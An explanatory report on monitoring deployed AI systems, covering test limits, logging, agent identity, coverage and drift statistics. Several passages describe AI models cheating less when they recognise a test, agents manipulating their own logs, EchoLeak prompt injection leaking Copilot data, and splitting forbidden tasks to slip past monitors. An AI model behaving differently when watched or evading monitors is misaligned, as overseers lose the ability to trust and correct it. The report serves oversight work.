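# Monitoring Deployed AI Systems: What to Watch, How Harm Is Detected, and What Monitoring Misses

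## What it means to monitor a deployed AI system

Monitoring a deployed AI system means repeatedly measuring how it behaves in real use, how people use it, and what effects follow. The aim is to notice harm, or a fault that is about to cause harm, soon enough for someone to act. These systems include hospital programs that predict which patients will get worse, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which work over many steps and use tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages.

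Monitoring of deployed AI systems grew out of quality-assurance methods for ordinary software. Software developers were converging on those methods by 2008, and machine-learning teams later adapted them to their own models, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the report's assessment, these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems require.

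An AI system is deployed when it is in real use, inside or outside the company that built it. Internal use counts because a company's own staff can give a new model permissions and access to code and data before any customer does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for internal traffic alone. The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and makes it available, and the deployer is the one that uses it for its own purposes or customers. If a bank builds a customer-service agent on one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A company that uses its own model is both provider and deployer.

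An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, as when an agent tries to delete a customer database and fails only because it lacks permission. Legal definitions of an incident differ mainly on whether harm must already have happened. Near misses are worth collecting because they expose a weakness before it causes harm. Mature high-risk industries include near misses in their detection systems, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

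### Why tests before release are not enough

Providers test their models before release, sometimes extensively, but some failures are too rare for testing to catch reliably. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request well one time and badly the next, and a tester who sees one good answer cannot rule out a bad one. Suppose a hypothetical assistant, called "the example assistant" in later calculations, holds 10 million conversations a day and gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000. If the provider tests it in 10,000 conversations of the same kind, the chance of seeing no such failure is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. On the first day of real use, there will be about 100 such failures.

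Testers can improve these odds by aiming at the failures they expect. This does little to find failures nobody thought of, and it makes the results a poor guide to how often failures occur in real use, because deliberately hard questions do not resemble ordinary traffic. Most tests also run in controlled settings, without the half-explained requests, odd documents and long digressions of real use.

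The traffic also changes. Users bring tasks the provider did not plan for, and different ones each year. Researchers at OpenAI note that AI use has changed so much in a few years that older public conversations may not reveal the failures of current use, or may reveal them at the wrong rates.

One remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes taking recent conversations with identifying details removed, keeping the opening of each, and having the new model write the next reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted the direction of error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. This improves on invented test questions, but it requires records from an earlier deployment, so it depends partly on monitoring,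 and it can only replay tasks that users have already brought.

Another difficulty is that some models can detect when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts from a set of 746 came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest.

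Reading what a model writes is not a reliable way to tell whether it recognizes that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AI Security Institute figures for two Anthropic models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

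It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The figures also come from one added line in one artificial environment, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Still, a model that behaves this way will look better in a test it recognises than it is in use.

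*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap. It compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting it in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the line added there also hinted at what the benchmark was about.

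According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a test can still be a fair sample of a model's behaviour when the task itself makes the model suspicious, for instance because the stakes are implausibly high. The same task would arouse the same suspicion if it came up in real use. Cues that exist only in the test environment are a problem because the model's reaction to them may not carry over to real use.

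Providers cannot yet correct test results for a model's recognition that it is being tested, because they do not know whether recognition always makes models look safer, or by how much. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of which way those choices went. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar findings for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Providers therefore have to estimate the rate of failure in real use at least partly from measurements of real use.

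### Six things to watch

Rao and colleagues' report, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, groups what those measurements might cover into six categories, each with a guiding question. The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drafted an initial set of categories from 23 papers, partly by prompting three language models with the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops, with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government, and 157 participants in a larger session that commented on the draft. The report gives a total of over 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Meanwhile, the literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The faults in the table are invented, and all concern the example assistant.

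| Category | NIST's question | An example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | After an update, the assistant misreads dates in documents that users paste in. |
| Operations | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Servers in one region cut long answers off halfway. |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | The assistant agrees with users' mistaken beliefs, and they rate those answers highly. |
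| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Hidden text on a web page makes the assistant send a user's private files to a stranger. |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A deployer ranks job applicants with the assistant, against the provider's terms of use. |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Students who use the assistant for every essay become worse writers over several years. |

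Some of these faults are much easier to see than others. The truncated answers show up in server records within minutes, if someone collects the records from every region. To catch the misread dates, a monitor needs ground truth, the correct answer to check an output against, and nobody has written one down for most conversations. The flattering answers are even harder to detect for a provider who relies on user ratings, because they raise the ratings. The harm to the students' writing doesn't appear in any single conversation, so a provider could read all 10 million a day and miss it.

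The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, and are based on what practitioners and researchers discuss rather than on counts of actual failures. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and security a smaller share. The team suggests that research on human factors may be lagging behind practitioners' concerns, which seems plausible, though the mix of people invited to the workshop could also explain some of the difference.

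The report covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, and leaves out societal indicators and broader economic trends. But the students' decline would appear in that kind of outside measurement. Monitoring, as used here, therefore includes a system's effects on people, even when the evidence lies outside the provider's systems.

### How long it takes to notice

Time to detection is the time from the start of a harmful event or fault until someone responsible knows of it. It can be divided into four stages. First, the harm has to leave a trace, such as a log entry or a complaint. Second, a person or program has to collect the trace. Third, a detector has to raise an alert. Fourth, a person has to recognise that the alert means a real problem, and the time to act begins when they do.

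Imagine an online shop whose AI customer-service agent can issue refunds. At 9:00 on Monday, after an update, the agent starts sending refunds to the wrong customers.

- The payment system writes a log entry only when a refund settles, which for the first one is at 11:00. Two hours have passed.
- A program copies the day's logs to a central store at 3:00 on Tuesday, 16 hours later.
- At 6:00 a daily check compares refunds with orders and raises an alert. That adds three hours.
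- The alert waits in a queue behind some two hundred others until an analyst opens it at 10:00 on Wednesday and sees what is going on. That adds 28 hours.

Detection took 49 hours. If the analyst then needs another two hours to switch off the agent's access to refunds, the harm lasts 51 hours, and every wrong refund issued in that time adds to the shop's losses. Buying a detector that checks each log entry the instant it reaches the central store would save at most three hours, because other delays account for at least 46 of the 49.

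Stages that run on a schedule can also turn a small delay into a long one. If the first refund had settled at 3:05 on Tuesday instead of 11:00 on Monday, it would have missed the nightly copy by five minutes and waited almost a full day for the next one. Settling an hour earlier on Monday would not have got it copied any sooner, because the copy would still have run at 3:00.

People can also detect problems. A customer who phones to ask about a missing refund may well notice the problem before the daily check does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were faults in running services, which users notice quickly, whereas slower or subtler harms may give nobody a reason to call.

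In the shop's case, most of the delay came from the queue, and queues depend on how often detectors are wrong. Four quantities describe these errors. Suppose 1,000 of the example assistant's 10 million daily conversations are attempts to get help with fraud. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful, is then one in 10,000. A detector's sensitivity is the share of those 1,000 conversations that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of the other 9,999,000 that it flags. Precision is the share of all flagged conversations that are such attempts.

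Precision affects analysts most directly because it determines how much of their day goes to real cases. Even if a detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay the same, its precision falls as the harm becomes rarer, because there are fewer real cases to find but about as many harmless conversations to flag by mistake. A detector that did well on a test set in which half the conversations were fraudulent can therefore fill the queue with false alarms in real traffic, where fraud is rarer.

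## What has to be recorded, and who can see it

Detectors and the analysts who decide whether an alert is real both rely on records. Explaining a fault takes more detailed records than noticing it. The online shop's daily check could catch the wrong refunds, but to find out why the agent issued them, the shop needs records of the agent's inputs, outputs and intermediate steps.

### What a useful record holds

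A single question and answer may show most of what went wrong with a simple chatbot, but an agent's failure can build up over dozens of steps, each depending on the last. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents, and recommends recording the whole path that led to the harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from possible causes and identifies the evidence that would reveal each one. The table draws on both papers.

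| What to record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs: the user's messages and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Whether the request was unclear, mistaken or malicious |
| Outputs, including any written reasoning | At which step the agent went wrong |
| Versions and settings of the model, prompt and surrounding software | Whether an update caused the fault, and how to rerun the case |
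| Retrieved documents, and what the agent read from or wrote to its memory | Whether false, outdated or malicious text misled the agent |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent chose a wrong action or acted sensibly on a wrong answer |
| Permissions, and the identity behind each call | Whether the agent had more power than it needed, and who granted it |
| Human approvals and overrides | Whether a person really checked the action |
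| The eventual outcome | Whether an action that technically succeeded did harm |

A web page that misled an agent may be gone a day later, so a link to it is not enough. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend saving the source's version number, or a full copy if the source has no versions or the agent can edit it. The agent's written reasoning is useful because it sometimes contains the false assumption or bad plan in plain words, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

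Records of an agent's permissions should include more than a list of what it may do. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes a sample log entry that links a single tool call to the session, the agent's plan at the time, the permission it used and the version of the policy that allowed it. With entries like that, an investigator could find which calls used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan.

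### Reconstructing a wrong refund

Suppose that Ana, a customer of the shop, asks for a refund on order 4471, a $180 coat, and the money goes to another customer, Ben. The investigator starts from the payment record, which carries a correlation identifier, a code that every system working on the same task adds to its log entries. A search for the code brings up the rest:

1. At 9:40 on Monday, Ana asks the agent to refund order 4471.
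2. The agent, running on the same model and prompt as the week before, sends "4471" to the order-lookup tool.
3. The tool, in a version installed at 9:00 that morning, returns two orders. Ben's, number 14471, is at the top, and Ana's is below it.
4. The agent requests a refund for the order at the top.
5. The shop requires staff approval for refunds above $100. An employee approves this one after two seconds, on a screen that displays the amount but no name.
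6. The payment system reports success.

The update had switched the tool from exact matches to partial ones, and the agent took the first result without checking the name. The shop can restore exact matching at once, then add a name check and put the customer's name on the approval screen. It can also see from the approval record that the human check it had designed barely existed. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy by design from its autonomy in practice, and this agent had more in practice than by design.

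Suppose the shop logged tool calls but not their results. Step 3 would be missing, and the log would show a correct lookup followed by a wrong refund, exactly as if the model had confused two numbers. The investigator would probably rewrite the prompt or change the model, and the tool would keep returning the wrong order first. Running the lookup again might not help, because someone could have changed the tool or the orders by Wednesday. Losing the approval record would do less damage, since the investigator could still find the cause. Without the version numbers, the investigator would still have the two search results, but the shop would have trouble working out when the fault began and which other refunds to reverse.

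EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the same problem in a real product. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Finding out, and judging whether the fix was adequate, would require the activity logs, the model's reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences, none of which was public.

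### What each party can see

The shop's investigator had every record in one place, which is unusual. More often, a shop buys its agent from a software company, which builds it on a provider's model and runs that model on a cloud host's servers. The table shows what each party can typically see, though this varies by contract.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How it trained and changed the model; traffic on servers it runs itself | What happened after an answer left its servers |
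| Cloud host | Which customers use which models, and how much | What the customers use them for, if it has promised not to read the traffic |
| Application developer | Its own prompts, tools and usage records | The model's training; events in the deployer's other systems |
| Deployer | Its orders, payments, staff decisions and complaints | Unannounced changes to the model; the same fault at other companies |
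| User | Their own conversation and what followed from it | The system prompt, most tool calls, other users' experiences |
| Affected person | The harm | Often, that an AI system was involved at all |

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it sees far more of a ChatGPT conversation than of one in another company's product built on an open-weight model.

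*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts monitoring information into three kinds. Integration and usage information covers which products and industries use a model, and how heavily. Hosts usually hold it. Application use information covers what people do with a particular product, and the application developer usually holds it. Impact and incident information covers the effects on people and society, which outsiders can often observe better than any company in the supply chain.

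They argue that someone has to connect the three. For example, twenty employers might screen job applications with products built on the same model, which gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. Each employer sees only its own rejections, and a rejected applicant sees only one and may never learn that software was involved. The host could see that twenty recruitment products depend on one model but not who was turned down. To find the pattern, someone has to link the shared model, the screening task and the rejections.

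Stein and colleagues want governments to do this work because governments can compel companies to report and have less reason to keep the results private. But collecting some of the numbers they suggest could distort the behaviour being measured. They acknowledge that a company that has to report how often it catches misuse has a reason to catch less of it.

### Identifying agents and joining their logs

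If the shop's agent logs in to the payment system with an employee's password, the payment company will record that the employee issued the refunds. An agent identifier avoids this by marking a request or other output as coming from an agent, and sometimes from a particular one. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) set out three design choices: which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and how specific it is. A label that shows only that the sender is an AI agent protects privacy better, but a unique identifier helps an investigator find the agent's owner. Chan and colleagues also propose attaching an "agent card" with details such as the underlying model, the tools the agent may use and the people responsible for it.

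Some companies already use identifiers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that websites can verify that the requests come from that agent. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so stolen credentials don't work elsewhere. Researchers also increasingly favour "on-behalf-of" credentials, which prove both the agent's identity and what a user has authorised it to do. A valid signature does not show whether the user wanted a particular action.

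Identifiers work less well for agents that exist for only a few seconds. An agent can start several helpers, give each a piece of the job and shut them down, and long-lasting credentials are impractical for such short-lived helpers. At workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, participants described tracking unexpected agent behaviour as an unsolved problem, partly because the industry has not agreed on a standard identifier. Marks hidden in an agent's text are a weak substitute for identifiers because a hostile user can often remove them.

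Even with good identifiers, investigators have to fit together logs from organisations that never planned to combine them. A correlation identifier works only if every organisation passes it on. The organisations' clocks may also disagree. If the shop's clock runs 90 seconds ahead of the payment company's, an approval at 9:42:00 will appear in the shop's log as 9:43:30, while a refund sent ten seconds after the approval will appear in the payment log as 9:42:10. The combined record would show the refund before the approval, suggesting that the agent had bypassed the approval.

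The organisations may also have reason to distrust one another. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) considers a case in which one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent, the resulting action causes harm, and the companies disagree about whether anyone authorised it. Each holds a log that it could have edited. In a tamper-evident log, every entry includes a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code, so an edit can be detected because it breaks the match with all later entries. If the companies also deposit the codes with a third party, neither can rewrite its log undetected.

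This protects entries once a system has written them, but it doesn't ensure that they were accurate when written. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, which is a good reason to keep the logging outside the agent's control. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which links between entries also reveal which records are missing, so an investigator can still narrow down what the agent might have done. That would help a great deal when records are lost, but only for actions that went through the logging system.

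Laws and contracts can prevent companies from sharing logs at all. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a provider may have promised business customers not to pass on their information. Rao and colleagues list both as barriers to monitoring.

### Coverage and its blind spots

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor examines. It limits how much harm even a good detector can find. Suppose a monitor examines 8 million of the example assistant's 10 million daily conversations, which is 80% coverage, and has a sensitivity of 90% on those. If the 1,000 daily fraud attempts are spread evenly across all conversations, 800 fall within the monitored part and the detector flags 720 of them.

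Fraudsters have good reason to favor conversations that aren't monitored. If half of them move to the 2 million unmonitored conversations, the monitor will examine only 500 attempts and flag 450. Coverage will still be 80% and the detector will still catch 90% of the attempts it examines, so the only change in the provider's statistics may be an apparent fall in fraud.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, create the largest blind spot. A person who runs one on a rented cloud server leaves some trace with the host, but a person who runs one on their own machine leaves none with the provider or any host. Stein and colleagues expect data from such small, scattered users to be difficult to collect at scale. Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated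 that models running locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026) use this example in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* to argue for collecting reports along the whole supply chain.

Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could at least watch for very large deployments, which use too much computing power to hide easily. This would miss an agent that one person runs on one good computer. But the agent's actions on other people's systems may still leave a trace. For example, a bank can log a suspicious transfer without knowing which model requested it.

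Staff who use personal accounts at work create a different gap. Participants in the NIST workshops pointed out that when an employee pastes a customer's file into a personal chatbot account, the employer has no record of it. The chatbot's provider may have the conversation but no way to tell that it concerns the employer's customer. Because the provider's monitor covers this activity but the employer's does not, a coverage figure means little unless readers know which monitor it describes.

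A provider whose contract bars it from storing conversations may still examine every one, because a filter can check each message as it passes and then discard it. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for customers with such contracts evaluate each interaction separately, but some serious risks become visible only across several. Someone could therefore get a forbidden task past the monitor by splitting it into twenty innocent-looking requests, even if the monitor examined them all. The provider would also have no records from which to reconstruct what happened if a fault came to light a week later.

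Finally, some activity never reaches a monitor because nobody connected it. A team may build an internal tool that calls the model directly, bypassing the usual logging, or an agent may start other agents that are not connected to the monitor. In 2024, Chan and colleagues knew of no reliable way to tell when one agent had created another. One simple check is to compare the number of requests billed with the number that reached the monitor, since unlogged requests are still billed.

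Logging a system's activity does not guarantee that anyone reads the log. In the summer of 2026, AI models in an OpenAI security evaluation compromised another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang report that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Some of the evidence was probably available before developers looked for it.

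### How long to keep logs

Logs contain sensitive information, which is a strong privacy reason to keep them only briefly. People tell assistants about their illnesses, and companies paste in contracts and unreleased code. An agent's log can reveal even more, because it may include the contents of every file and inbox the agent opened. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents act for people in most areas of life, information about the agents will also reveal information about the people, which governments or the companies running the agents could abuse. A large store of logs is also a target for theft, and deleting conversations sooner leaves fewer to steal or leak.

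Investigators want records kept for a long time because harm can be slow to appear. Thirty days would have been enough for the shop, which found its fault in 49 hours, but not for the job applicants, whose pattern might take a year of hiring to emerge. Attackers can also plant false information in an agent's memory a little at a time, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act may run out before anyone recognises what happened.

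Two of the largest providers currently use much shorter retention periods than that. OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse of its developer service for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal duties and for preventing harm, and approved customers can have their content left out. For its most capable models, Anthropic set 30 days as the default minimum and made zero retention unavailable. The rule extended to cloud hosts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its documentation that customers must agree to share data with the model's provider before using certain models.

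Businesses objected that the data retention requirement kept them from using the models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to back away from the requirement in September 2026. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, combines automated monitoring with an option for customers to store the retained data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases starting in fall 2026.

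OpenAI is testing a similar compromise, called Private Safety Processing. It looks for signs of misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The data stays on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys.

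Both systems could restore some of the monitoring that zero retention prevents, because they let a monitor connect one interaction with the next. They help investigators less. If the signal is wrong or too vague, the provider has to ask the customer for the evidence, and a customer who caused the harm has a motive to refuse or delete it. The arrangement is much better suited to protecting a hospital's patient records than to investigating a company that used the model for fraud.

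Retention periods can vary. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and setting a longer period from the start where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests removing sensitive passages or storing only a summary of where information came from. Summaries are often enough to show how people use a system, but they can lose the detail that explains a fault. A summary recording that the shop's agent "looked up the order and issued a refund" would be accurate but omit the two search results that explained why Ben got Ana's money.

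## Detecting that a system's performance has changed

A system that gets 2% of its answers wrong will make more errors on some days than on others, even when nothing about it has changed. A monitor has to distinguish this variation from a real decline. This requires knowing which answers were wrong, which is often the hardest part.

Performance can decline because of a change in the inputs, in the correct answers or in the system itself. Suppose the example assistant answers questions about tax. As the filing deadline approaches, more people ask about it, so the inputs change. When a new law raises a tax allowance, the correct answer to the same question changes. When the provider installs a new version or a server develops a fault, the system changes. Drift covers changes in the inputs and in how they relate to correct answers, but not updates or faults. The remedy depends on the cause,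 since a provider can undo a bad update within minutes, but going back to an older version won't fix answers that a new law has made wrong.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains how statisticians divide drift further. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. In concept drift, the correct answers change for the same inputs. In label shift, some answers become more common, as when flu spreads in winter but flu patients look the same as before. The paper covers clinical predictors, not language models. It cites a review that found post-deployment monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

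### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Changes in inputs are the easiest to test for because the test doesn't require correct answers. A two-sample test compares a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the length of a message. For every length, it computes the share of messages in each sample that are no longer than that, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the old messages have at most 50 words but only 45% of the new ones do, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. With 1,000 messages in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above 6 points only about one time in 20, so a gap of 15 points means the lengths have almost certainly changed.

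To compare what messages are about, a program first turns each message into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for messages that have similar meanings. A test called maximum mean discrepancy then compares how similar messages are within each of two samples with how similar they are across the samples. The program can estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce by shuffling all the messages together, splitting them at random many times and measuring the difference each time. Dolin and colleagues warn that these tests need larger samples and can miss real changes when each input is represented by so many numbers.

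The example assistant has the opposite problem, because large samples are easy to collect from 10 million conversations a day. With a million messages in each sample, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is statistically significant by the usual test. Almost any two weeks will differ by that much, so the provider also has to decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

A large change in inputs doesn't always make results worse. Suppose the assistant gets 5% of tax questions wrong and 1% of everything else. If a quarter of the questions are about tax, it gets 2% wrong overall. If that share rises to three quarters, it gets 4% wrong, even though its accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed. If people stop asking about tax, the error rate falls to 1%. A two-sample test would raise an alert in both cases. If the law changes while people keep asking the same questions, the test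 will not raise an alert, even though many answers are now wrong.

Dolin and colleagues therefore want a separate test of whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen in advance. They also propose testing whether errors have moved from one group of cases to another, because an average can hide this. If errors rise from 2% to 22% for a group that makes up 5% of cases, and stay at 2% for the rest, the overall rate rises only to 3%.

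### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks at results directly. Someone checks answers as they come in, and the test keeps a running score of the evidence that errors have become more common. Ewan Page introduced it in the 1950s for quality control. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (2025) cites proofs that, for a given rate of false alarms, it has the shortest expected delay in the worst case. It works as follows:

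1. Choose the normal error rate, p0, and a worse rate, p1, that the test should detect quickly. Here these are 2% and 4%.
2. Start the score, S, at zero.
3. After each checked answer, add a number L to the score. For a wrong answer, L = ln(p1/p0) = ln 2 = 0.693. For a right answer, L = ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) = ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.
4. If the score is now below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alert when the score reaches the threshold, h, which here is 5.

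Steps 3 and 4 together give the formula S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + L(n)), where n counts the checked answers.

L measures how much better an error rate of 4% explains the answer than a rate of 2% does. A wrong answer is twice as likely at 4%, so it adds ln 2 to the score. A right answer is only slightly less likely at 4%, so it subtracts very little. Starting from zero, one wrong answer raises the score to 0.693. Twenty right answers then lower it to 0.281, and another wrong one raises it to 0.974. Without the reset to zero, a year of good answers would build up a large negative score, which wrong answers from a new fault would have to cancel before the score could trigger an alarm.

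When errors rise to 4%, the average step is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.00793 per case. At the normal error rate, it is −0.00634. The standard approximation for the detection delay is (h − 1 + e^−h)/0.00793 = 4.007/0.00793, or about 505 cases. For the time between false alarms, it is (e^h − h − 1)/0.00634 = 142.4/0.00634, or about 22,400 cases. If people check 100 cases a day, the test detects the change after about five days and raises a false alarm about every seven months.

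The approximation assumes the score always lands exactly on 5, but each wrong answer adds 0.693, which usually carries the score past 5. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (Pepelyshev and Polunchenko, 2015) gives formulas that correct for this. With them, detection takes about 540 cases, and false alarms are about 29,000 cases apart. The approximation therefore slightly underestimates the delay and overestimates how often false alarms occur.

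Each equal increase in the threshold adds the same delay to detection but multiplies the time between false alarms. The figures below use the simpler approximation and assume 100 checked cases a day.

| Threshold | Average time to detect a rise from 2% to 4% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 days | 25 days |
| 5 | 5.1 days | 7 months |
| 7 | 7.6 days | 4.7 years |

For one monitor, raising the threshold from 5 to 7 may not be worth an extra two and a half days of wrong answers. The higher threshold looks better for a provider that runs 200 such monitors for different products and languages, because at a threshold of 5 they would together raise almost one false alarm a day.

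These are averages, and individual delays vary a lot. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, designed a CUSUM for an electronic part made for the US nuclear weapons programme. In simulations, it took a median of 881 parts to detect a rise in defects from 0.5% to 1%, but one run in 20 took fewer than about 172 and one in 20 took more than about 3,500.

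The calculation also assumes that the normal error rate is known. If the assistant's normal rate is 3% but the provider sets p0 at 2%, the test will raise an alert about every two weeks even though nothing has changed. Estimating the rate accurately takes a lot of checking, since even 1,000 checked cases leave a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points around an estimate of 2%.

Another assumption is that each error is independent of the last. But one confused user may send ten versions of the same question, or one broken tool may spoil every step of an agent's task. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the effect in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, for a process with a normal error rate of 1%. False alarms came about 29,200 cases apart when errors were independent, but about 7,000 cases apart when the chance of an error immediately after another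 error was about 21%, even though the overall error rate was still 1%. Checking at most one conversation per user per day can reduce the problem.

### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

A provider might prefer a more familiar method, such as testing each day's 100 cases at the usual 5% significance level. At an error rate of 2%, five or more errors occur on about 5% of days, so the provider could raise an alert whenever there are at least five. But this would produce a false alarm about once every 20 days, and the chance of at least one in a 30-day month is 79%.

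The provider can require more errors before raising an alert. With a limit of seven, false alarms come about 246 days apart, roughly as far apart as with the CUSUM. But the daily test then takes an average of 9.4 days to detect a rise to 4%, compared with a little over five for the CUSUM. It is slower because it counts each day's errors separately. It would not raise an alert after four days in a row with five errors each, even though together those days would be strong evidence of a change.

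Retesting all the accumulated results every day keeps the earlier evidence, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and months of good answers dilute a recent decline. Statisticians have developed "anytime-valid" tests, which keep the risk of a false alarm below a set level no matter how often someone checks. Dolin and colleagues recommend related methods for deployments that monitor many features, user groups and performance measures at once. These methods aim to limit the share of alerts that are false.

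*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a review by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), says that two-sample tests and running tests serve different purposes, and advises choosing between them based on how serious false alarms and late detection would be. It also suggests building a learned score that tracks quality, checking that it is well calibrated, and only then monitoring it over time with a running test. This is a promising way to extend these methods to language models, whose outputs are rarely just right or wrong, but much of the difficulty then lies in building the score.

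### When correct answers come late or never

When a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 90 days, it may take 90 days to find out that the prediction was wrong. A fault that a CUSUM chart would detect in five days if outcomes were known immediately would then take 95 days to detect. With an assistant, the people monitoring it usually never learn the correct answer, and some requests, such as one for a wedding toast, have no defined correct answer.

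One remedy is to measure an earlier outcome instead. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using 30-day readmission in place of a 90-day outcome. This cuts the wait by two months, but it is reliable only if the link between the two outcomes stays the same. If a hospital starts sending patients home earlier, more of them may return in the first month, and the model could look worse or better for reasons unrelated to its predictions.

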